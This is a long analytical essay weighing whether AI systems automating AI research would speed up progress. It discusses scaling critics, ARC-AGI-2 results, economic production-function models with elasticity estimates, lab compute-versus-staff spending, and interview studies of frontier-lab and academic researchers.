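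Sutskever's main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A model that excels at hard coding tests may fix one bug by introducing a second, and then fix the second by bringing back the first. He compares it to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A classmate who did nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. Three days after the interview, he posted a qualification on X, writing that current methods will keep improving but "something important" will still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

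Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long held that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and still did in 2026. He wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan, and he left Meta to start a company that works on them. Sutskever credits him with a standard example of the gap between human and AI learning, which is that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours.

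Most of these people have ties to industry, so the division over scaling isn't simply between universities and companies. Welling was a vice-president at Qualcomm as well as a professor in Amsterdam, according to TWIML AI, a podcast that interviewed him. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion on the promise of a different technical approach. The critics who founded companies also have a financial interest in the need for new ideas, just as Amodei and Clark have one in scaling.

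### Falling returns to scale

Sara Hooker questions how much performance a lab gets for its compute. According to MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism*, she used to head Cohere's research lab and worked at Google DeepMind before that. In a 2024 essay on AI regulation, she asked whether bigger is always better, and in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) she argues that the relation between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (weights), outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Dubach reports that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

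The small models needed more compute than these comparisons suggest. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Falcon has 22.5 times as many parameters as the small Llama, but its makers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3. Falcon therefore took about five times as much compute. The smaller model still did better, so something other than compute made a large difference. That could have been a new idea or patient work on the data, and we can't tell which from a leaderboard.

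Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that returns to compute diminish so strongly that the richest labs will eventually have little advantage. The scaling law given earlier shows how this could happen. If one lab has compute C and its rival has r times as much, the difference between their losses is

kC^(−α) × (1 − r^(−α))

The richer lab's lead can't exceed kC^(−α), the poorer lab's reducible loss, however large r becomes, and that loss shrinks as C grows. If the exponent is 0.15 and the poorer lab's reducible loss is 0.30, a rival with ten times the compute gets to about 0.21, a lead of 0.09. After both labs increase their compute a thousandfold, the lead is only 0.03. Gundlach and colleagues limit the result to models that predict the next token on a fixed distribution of data. It need not hold for a lab that changes the data or the objective,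 as labs did when they added reinforcement learning.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes a similar complaint about better algorithms. A year of algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to about a third, but the requirement still grows exponentially with quality, and a computer scientist who had only lowered the constant in front of an exponential would not claim much progress. This seems too harsh, because the constant falls every year. Ten years at that rate would cut the compute needed nearly 60,000-fold. With an exponent of 0.15, one such year removes about 15% of the reducible loss with no extra compute, and a lab whose automated engineers doubled the pace would remove about 28%. Refinements to an existing design can therefore achieve a lot as long as they continue. Falling returns make scaling expensive, but they don't by themselves prove that the design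 is missing anything.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the critics' case against the inference from engineering to research runs roughly like this:

1. Present models lack abilities that people have, above all learning from few examples and continuing to learn on the job.
2. More compute and data won't supply these abilities.
3. Supplying them takes ideas that nobody can specify in advance.
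4. Automated engineers carry out specifications and improve measured scores, so they would perfect the present design without closing the gap.

Sutskever's account of research taste gives the best reason to believe that such ideas are hard to specify. He told Patel that a "top-down belief" about how things must work sustains a researcher when experiments go badly. A failed experiment may mean that the idea is wrong or that the code has a bug, and the data alone often can't show which. Someone who trusts the data every time will abandon some correct ideas. This is a problem for the proposal to replace taste with search, because a search that keeps whatever scores best will discard an idea whose first implementation scores badly.

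He also doubts that many copies of one researcher would help much, since research benefits from people who think differently. He believes models from different companies resemble each other because they all learn from much the same text. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports his view, since their nine copies of Claude soon settled on a few approaches when people gave them no hints.

Yet the critics describe the missing ideas in ways that partly undercut the claim that automated engineers couldn't find them. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and has published one of the algorithms he would use. If it works, the idea already exists, and the remaining work is to implement it, test it at scale and fix what breaks. Sutton also told Patel that when networks generalise well, it is because researchers "fiddle" with them until they do. AI agents already do that sort of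 work in bulk. Sutskever similarly remembers the age of research as a time when people tried one thing after another until something interesting happened.

Automated engineers could test many new ideas if the important ones can be shown to work with little compute. Sutskever says that AlexNet needed two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people were convinced by the Transformer only as they confirmed it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. The two sides in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an online debate, disagree on the same point. One says that the Transformer and two other major advances came from experiments that would take about an hour on a single modern chip, while the other says that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to deliver their benefit.

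The claim about unspecifiable ideas is plausible but unproven. It is strongest for ideas that fail their early tests and don't score well on any current measure, and weak for published ideas that labs haven't yet scaled.

### Does sample efficiency matter?

Sample efficiency, the amount a system learns from each example, is the clearest candidate for a missing ability. *Headroom for AI development* estimates that people learn language from about 10,000 times less data than models do. A recent model in Microsoft's Phi series was trained on 10 trillion tokens, so by that estimate a person would need about a billion. The model was still weaker than GPT-4 on most measures. Better-chosen tokens might narrow the gap, although the Phi series was already an attempt to choose them well.

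Evolution may give people a head start. Sutskever finds this convincing for vision and movement, on which our ancestors' survival depended for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. Since people learn these recent skills quickly and reliably too, he infers that they have a better learning algorithm, and that machines could have one as well. He has views on what that algorithm is but told Patel that he couldn't discuss them. He also says that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make them harder to match.

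In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei called it a puzzle that models need trillions of words when people don't, but he doubts that this gap matters much. He places pre-training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a model starts from random weights while a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. On this view, most of the data serves to make up for that difference, and once trained, a model can learn quickly from whatever is in its context.

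An economic argument also supports Amodei's side. The Phi model took in 10 trillion tokens, as many as 10,000 people who each take in a billion. But the lab pays to train the model only once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. If millions of customers want a skill and plenty of text describes it, a model that learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person could still be cheaper than a person.

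The reply is much less convincing where examples are scarce, as they are for choosing research problems. A model might still choose well by applying what it learned from decisions where examples are easier to get. But that requires generalisation, which Sutskever says models are bad at. So the gap in sample efficiency may matter a good deal for choosing what to work on, even if it hardly matters for engineering.

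### Reasoning models as a test

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. People who attribute AI progress to new ideas and people who attribute it to scaling both cite o1 as evidence.

As Sutskever describes this kind of training, the model takes thousands of steps of reasoning or action on a problem before producing a solution. Training then grades the solution and applies that grade to every step that led to it. Most of the ingredients were old. Sutton had helped invent the underlying reinforcement learning methods decades earlier, and researchers already knew that language models do better when they write out their reasoning. The new part was combining these on problems with checkable answers, so that a model learned long and useful chains of thought for itself.

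Labs then scaled it. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. By late 2025, Sutskever had gathered from posts on Twitter that companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. He isn't sure "scaling" is the right word for finding a new way to train models and then using compute on it. Amodei sees reinforcement learning as one more objective that improves smoothly with compute, as one would expect from his 2017 memo.

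The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Labs that had only enlarged pre-training would have missed a far better use of their compute, and the critics are right to count this as an idea. But it needed no new architecture, and others followed quickly once OpenAI had shown that it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. If future advances are similar, automated engineers might find some of them by trying combinations of known methods. In 2023, it would have been harder to decide that this combination deserved a large share of a lab's compute before anyone had seen it work.

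Sutskever's suggestion for improving the method shows how an idea can substitute for compute. The model is graded only at the end, so it learns nothing from a long attempt until it has finished. A value function, which estimates along the way how well the attempt is going, could show after a thousand steps that the model took a wrong turn at the start. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks a lab could achieve the same results without them, "just more slowly". He thinks poor generalisation is a deeper problem, and he doesn't claim that a value function would solve it.

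### The ARC-AGI-2 record

ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in 2025, tests generalisation more directly than contest mathematics. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People can do this without special knowledge. The best AI systems scored 3.0% in May 2025, and by July 2026 the best verified score was 92.5%.

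Within 14 months, new results showed that 3.0% was not close to the limit for systems built on language models. The record also casts doubt on Sutton's claim to Patel in September 2025 that "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." Sutton dismissed success in olympiad mathematics, arguing that a problem with only one right answer doesn't require generalisation, which he described as picking the good solution when several are possible. An ARC puzzle comes close to that description, since many rules usually fit the few examples given and the solver has to choose the sensible one.

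The puzzles don't answer other parts of the critics' case. They don't test continual learning, because a model can solve each one from its context and forget it afterwards. They also don't show that models have become efficient learners overall. A system may need only three examples of a new rule, but it also draws on everything it learned from trillions of tokens, much as Amodei suggests.

Part of the rise may also come from practice, as with the student who practiced for 10,000 hours. Sutskever suspects that researchers take inspiration from well-known tests when they design reinforcement learning tasks, because they want good scores on release day. ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles secret, so a lab can't train on the answers, but it can train on any number of similar puzzles.

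The scores are weak evidence of whether the progress came from ideas or from scale, since frontier labs publish few details of how they train their models. A lab could have gone from 3% to over 90% either through thousands of small engineering fixes and more compute or through two unpublished inventions.

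## The case that compute would set the pace whoever did the work

If most of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores came from scale, the critics of language models were too pessimistic. But the same finding would weaken the case that automated engineers will speed up research, because a lab can run a thousand copies of an AI engineer and still have the same number of chips. The larger the share of past progress that came from compute, the less a lab should gain from replacing human labour with AI labour while its compute stays fixed.

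According to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Together with the threefold yearly gain from better methods, that makes roughly a 13-fold annual increase. If training compute stopped growing, only the factor of three would remain, and automated researchers would have to improve methods about 2.4 times as fast to keep up the old pace.

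A fixed supply of chips also limits how many ideas a lab can test, because testing a new method usually means training models with it. How much this second limit matters depends on how far extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists of AI have tried to measure.

### What a hundred times the labour would buy

A production function relates what goes into a process to what comes out. For research with two inputs, a common form is

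Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is research output, K is research compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If labour becomes 1% dearer relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

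Suppose that a = 0.5, that K and L both start at 1, and that AI systems then multiply labour by 100 while compute stays at 1. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. If σ = 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), and output is the square root of 100, which is 10. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

| Labour multiplied by | Output if σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
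|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and output has a ceiling however much labour the lab adds. At σ = 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law again, with compute as the part that nobody can speed up. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

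AI labour also uses compute, because each AI researcher runs on chips that could be running experiments. If a lab in the σ = 0.5 case gave a fifth of its research compute to its hundredfold AI workforce, output would rise about 1.6-fold instead of twofold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, so labs already face this trade-off.

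### Lambert's brakes

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open Tülu 3 models, makes the argument without algebra. His 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress* responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which coding agents mature into research agents. As Lambert describes it, AI progress in the scenario goes from 2 times to 100 times its normal speed within a few years, counting the time experiments take. He thinks this is very unlikely.

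One of his reasons is that every leading lab is short of compute. He doubts that a company would give automated researchers free rein over billions of dollars' worth of it, when most of that compute already goes to fairly well-understood improvements to the next model. He also considers current progress "too correlated with increased compute" for a feedback loop to sustain itself. Superhuman coding might allow another few years of rapid progress as compute gets more expensive, but he expects progress to saturate after that.

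Lambert doesn't think compute is the only thing that slows research, which puts him close to the critics who say that progress needs new ideas. In his view, speed-ups as large as those in *AI 2027* would require research to be held back entirely by implementation and inefficient use of chips. He describes a messier process, in which people look through data, build intuitions and launch large runs on a hunch. While working on Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of synthetic instructions also improved the model's maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and says it isn't something one can reach through a series of small improvements.

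A reader who thinks an explosion is likely replied under the essay that *AI 2027* gets its largest speed-ups only after AI systems can do all of AI research, including the messy parts. In the reader's summary, a lab then uses a fifth of its compute to run 200,000 copies at 40 times human speed, equivalent to about eight million workers, but research goes only about 25 times faster. So the scenario already assumes steeply diminishing returns to labour, and much of the disagreement with Lambert is over how steep they are.

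### What labs spend on chips and on people

A lab's budget gives some evidence about the weight a. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimises its costs, each input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which research effort grows when that input grows by 1%. A lab that spends three-quarters of its research budget on compute is acting as though 1% more compute would add three times as much research effort as 1% more labour.

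The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spend in about that proportion. Both had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the figures. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Compute therefore made up 75% of the combined total at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai. Its share of research spending was probably higher, since some of the staff don't do research.

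R&D compute includes the final training runs and the experiments that precede them, but the final runs seem to be the smaller part. Epoch AI estimated that they used 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

With a = 0.75 instead of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies output by only 1.3 if σ = 0.5, by about 3 if σ = 1, and by about 11 if σ = 2. The table above may therefore overstate how much extra labour raises output at every value of σ.

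At Anthropic the sums are far larger and harder to divide. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute, $2.7 billion on serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs, which Epoch couldn't separate. The company's draft prospectus showed a higher total. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went to compute and infrastructure and the remaining $5.3 billion to staff and everything else.

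Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, reports that compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which implies total costs of about $17 billion. All other costs were therefore about $8 billion, including marketing, fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and pay for all staff.

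Anthropic probably spends more on research compute than on paying its researchers, although none of these figures shows researchers' pay separately. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The $5.93 billion works out at over $1.1 million per employee in six months, and many of those employees don't do research.

The filing also gives some evidence against Lambert's view. He suggested that if he was right, the share of compute spent on research would fall relative to the share spent on running models for customers, since a company with a strong research feedback loop would put research first. Instead, training, research and internal use rose from at least 51% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 to at least 66% a year later. This evidence is only mild because Anthropic had less compute than its customers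 wanted, and its internal use includes Claude doing ordinary work for the staff.

### Estimating the elasticity

Budget shares are enough to estimate the effect of a small increase in labour, but estimating the effect of a hundredfold increase also requires σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

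They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and chip prices from rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. If labs choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

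ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of the line is σ. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and labs responded by greatly increasing the compute they used per employee. On this first version, σ is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the leading models, which keep getting bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K with the number of such experiments a lab can afford, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its main training runs. This reverses the price trend. If a unit of compute halves in price while the leading model needs ten times as many units, a full-sized experiment costs five times as much. Experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet labs hardly replaced them with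 labour. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

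With a = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies output by about 35 in the version where σ is 2.58, and leaves it unchanged in the version where σ is zero.

The choice also decides whether automated research could feed on itself without more chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that methods improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of a lab's algorithms, F is the production function given earlier, and θ is a constant. φ measures whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI systems can do the research, better algorithms let a lab run more of them on the same chips, so L grows with A.

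If σ is above 1, progress becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, which earlier studies found possible, though on mixed evidence. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps F, and progress becomes explosive only when φ alone exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced explosive progress unaided.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to distrust the raw-compute version. If that version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but doing so changes it drastically. However, the version that accounts for run size rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to set research compute at a third of training compute for every lab in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments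 constant, so the ratio of experiments to staff changes only when headcount does. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which contributes to the version's near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.98).

Epoch AI estimates that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in the same year, which implies that research used nine times as much compute as training, although the two sources may separate research from training differently. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate if the true ratio was constant, because a constant factor drops out, but it could cause a large error if the ratio changed as the labs grew.

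Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but the σ of 0.89 in the last row of the table is on the other side of 1 from 2.58. In their theory, a σ below 1 puts a ceiling on output, though at 0.89 that ceiling is over 300 times the original output when a = 0.5. A hundredfold increase in labour would still multiply output by about 7, compared with 10 at σ = 1. For a forecast of the next few years, whether σ is near 0 or near 1 matters more than which side of 1 it falls on.

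### Getting more out of the same chips

One argument against compute being a hard limit is that better researchers can choose better experiments. If the best model's 2.3-fold advantage in TasteVal carried over to a whole lab, it would have the same effect as 2.3 times as many chips. In the example with σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour would then raise output about 4.5 times instead of 2. Whitfill and Wu's model can't represent this effect because it treats all labour as equally skilled. We would also learn little about it from their historical data, since no lab before 2025 could employ researchers much better than the best humans. But the advantage may not carry over, because TasteVal's tasks were small and a lab's most expensive decisions are about runs many thousands of times larger.

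Researchers can also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. If results from runs at a thousandth of full size carry over reliably, the lab can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model and note that it doesn't affect their conclusions if it stays constant. To change them, the factor would have to keep growing, so AI systems would have to become steadily better than people at predicting large runs from small ones. People's record is mixed, since scaling laws are extrapolations of this kind and the first ones for language models needed correcting.

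The most consequential reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu's equation lets A multiply the number of AI researchers but leaves research compute fixed. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, the lab can also run twice as many experiments at that standard. Both inputs then double, so F doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for explosive progress returns to φ + λ > 1 even when compute and labour are complements. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse feedback of this general kind in a model where research in one sector makes research in others more productive.

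This route doesn't work in Whitfill and Wu's second version. When methods improve, labs usually train a better model rather than use less compute. If experiments must be as large as the new model to be informative, each one takes the same share of the lab's compute as before, so the efficiency gain doesn't let the lab run more of them. The lab can run more if researchers can learn what they need from models only as good as last year's. Some of the largest improvements also seem to depend on scale, so they may not work in small runs at all.

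The first gains from AI systems working on efficiency were small. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, had cut the training time of the company's language models by 1%.

### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, avoid having to know σ. They ask whether progress in AI capabilities would speed up of its own accord if the supply of human labour and compute stopped growing, and they express the answer as a product of three terms:

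(return to research) × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to efficiency) > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency, headcount and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. The third term comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The term is the number of points gained when effective compute is multiplied by about 2.7, which is around 6.5.

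The middle term is the least certain, and a shortage of compute would lower it. It measures how much more research a lab gets done when its AI systems become one point better. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be to meet the condition. Each additional point would have to raise research effort by about 15%, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would have held at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

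The recent figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be about ninefold to reach the threshold.

Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and note that labour is only one part of research effort. If labour is a quarter of research spending, as the Chinese companies' accounts suggest, and σ is 1, making people four times as productive raises research effort by only about 40%, or 2% a point.

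The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, counting improvements made after the initial training on text. Using that estimate for the first term and leaving the others unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% figure but still above 2%. Research is probably also becoming more responsive to capabilities. They observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

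In a research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose AI systems are good at improving one part of training, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips, but poor at improving another, such as the architecture. If that code already runs the chips at half their theoretical maximum speed, perfecting it can at most double the speed. After that, progress would depend on the part AI systems are poor at improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check.

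### Buying more chips

All of these calculations hold compute fixed, but it rarely stays fixed for long. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Davidson and colleagues model this economic loop together with the technological one, and find that growth becomes explosive if the two are jointly strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity (growth without limit in a finite time) within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as tasks were automated fast enough.

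In such a model a growing economy can keep paying for more compute, so this suggests that the limit is temporary but is still broadly consistent with the claim that compute sets the pace. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration partly because they are slower, and Anthropic's accounts indicate how slow. The company's spending on compute nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but it says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A lab that automated its research tomorrow would have to work for about a year with roughly the chips it had already ordered, unless it took some from its customers.

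After that, the supply depends on electricity, capital and politics. Developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

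## What interviews and surveys show about lab staff and academics

The published arguments about scaling, new ideas and compute come mostly from founders, executives and well-known critics, so they don't show how common each view is among working researchers. Interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025 are the best evidence on whether lab staff are more likely than academics to hold the scaling-centred view. The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. The other five worked at large technology companies, a start-up and non-profits.

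### A clear path or major obstacles

Most participants expected AI systems to progress from helping with coding to doing their own research. The frontier-lab scientist who thought a very good coding model was already nearly a good researcher said it might need "a little bit of actual work", after which "you get superhuman ML R&D". But the scientist also said human time will stop limiting progress only when models can judge and rank their own answers, which they couldn't do until recently. Judging results is part of research taste, so even this scientist wasn't relying on coding ability alone.

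Participants disagreed about the remaining obstacles. Most current lab researchers saw a clear path of incremental improvements. Academics' views varied more, and several named major obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Former lab staff were divided, and most participants from other companies and non-profits saw major obstacles. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 participants who clearly answered expected "scaling" trends to continue until AI systems match human AI researchers.

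Field may have added the word "scaling". In the paper, the choice is between a clear, continuous path and large obstacles, and none of the 14 questions in the interview guide mentions scaling or the bitter lesson. The closest is a follow-up question about whether participants had in mind language models, systems made of several models, or a new paradigm. We therefore know roughly who expected a smooth path, but we can only infer that they expected it because they think compute and engineering matter most.

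The believers' reasons only partly support this inference. According to Field, they pointed to scaling laws, but also to the industry's record of progress despite scepticism and to METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, in hours of human work. The scientist quoted above used METR's trend for planning. If the length doubles every four months and a 40-hour task is five doublings away, agents will manage one in 20 months. A person can extend that trend without having a view on whether chips or ideas produced it.

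The disagreement didn't simply follow job titles either. One professor expected AI to improve itself through "a humongous search" over hyperparameters (the settings people choose before training) and anything else a lab can vary. The professor thought this could begin to automate what AI researchers do, given enough compute, and said of a PhD student's work, "I don't see any obstacle to automating them". This is close to Clark's picture of research as rerunning an experiment with different parameters.

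A PhD student took the opposite view and doubted that today's models could come up with "groundbreaking" ideas that change how the field works. One reason the student gave was that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will turn out to be that important. The student still expected AI systems to find ways of making pre-training significantly more efficient within a year or two.

### Ideas and execution

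Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Both optimists and sceptics drew this distinction, so it can't explain why they disagree. A sceptic can agree with Clark and Amodei about which part of research is harder but disagree about how much of that part a lab needs.

Two participants thought that AI systems can produce any number of ideas and that the hard part is validation, or telling the good ones from the bad. The PhD student argued that this is likely to stay hard because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Field adds that there is no answer key showing which hypotheses will prove promising, so a lab can't easily train a model to pick them.

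Researchers were still making the same distinction in the summer of 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) asked twelve of its authors, before the experiments began, what would be to blame if an agent failed to reach the highest standard they had set. Seven said creativity and judgement, two said metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), and one said execution. All twelve work on AI research, evaluation or policy, and they were judging what frontier agents could do as of June.

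Participants named compute as a limit in 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, and data in five. People who hold the scaling-centred view also have reason to worry about a compute shortage, so naming compute doesn't show which view a participant holds. Some participants treated the shortage as an engineering challenge, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth. One frontier-lab researcher saw no limit except perhaps data, which they said "determines the ceiling" of self-improvement.

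Someone can also expect a smooth path to automated research without expecting explosive growth afterwards. Sixteen participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. At least three of them must have been among the 12 who expected scaling trends to continue, because there were only 13 other participants.

### How firm the divide is

The sample was not random, and the way participants were recruited could have widened or narrowed the gap between labs and universities. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. Academics who work on these subjects probably take them more seriously than their colleagues do, which would make the gap in the sample smaller than the real one. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from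 MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. If most of the lab staff were recruited this way, they may have been more convinced than most lab staff that automated research is near.

Another weakness is how the researchers sorted participants into categories. Field alone devised the codes for themes in the transcripts, so his judgements could not be compared with a second reader's. For the charts that compare groups, the researchers had Claude assign each participant a position. They published one of their prompts, on a different question, and say they adapted it for the others. That prompt includes whether the participant works at a frontier lab or in academia. A model trained on many accounts of optimistic labs and sceptical professors might lean towards the expected answer when a transcript is ambiguous. Removing the affiliation before sorting would have prevented this.

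The sample is also very small, with seven lab researchers and nine academics. Suppose, for illustration, that six of the seven and four of the nine saw a clear path. If affiliation made no difference, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would still occur by chance about one time in seven. Field and colleagues make no claim about what AI researchers as a whole believe, and describe their aim as finding out why people expect different outcomes. Their work is more useful for that than for measuring the gap between the two groups.

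### Earlier interviews

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two were graduate students, and the rest came from open-source projects and a start-up. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on engineering tasks such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed mainly about when AI would be able to do the engineering and whether partial help would matter much before then.

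Their descriptions of their work also bear on the claim that nearly all the labour in AI research is engineering. They seem to spend little time planning and a lot of time writing and debugging code. One participant, who had spent at least a month implementing variants of one technique, thought that an agent able to run well-defined experiments would take over 60% of the job. Another expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six of the eight still stressed that planning is extremely important. One pointed out that a researcher who picks an uninteresting topic is stuck with it for the rest of the project.

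The participant who expected to save only hours or days had a more fundamental objection, which was that researchers see every decision in an experiment when they write it out by hand, and need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong later. If that is right, engineering and research taste are harder to separate than most people who argue about automation assume, because researchers acquire some of their judgement by doing the engineering. If a lab handed over all its coding to AI, its staff might be worse at choosing experiments after a few years.

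Two of Owen's participants predicted that within five years agents would implement and run experiments from a description in plain language. The other six expected mostly better assistants. Two years later, some research staff at leading labs were delegating all of their coding, so the two optimists were closer to being right. The effect on output is less clear. One of the pessimists had called a gain of 20% to 50% from coding assistants "pretty optimistic", and in February 2026 Amodei guessed that the gain for Anthropic as a whole was still only 15% to 20%. The company's staff, however, have given much higher estimates of their own productivity.

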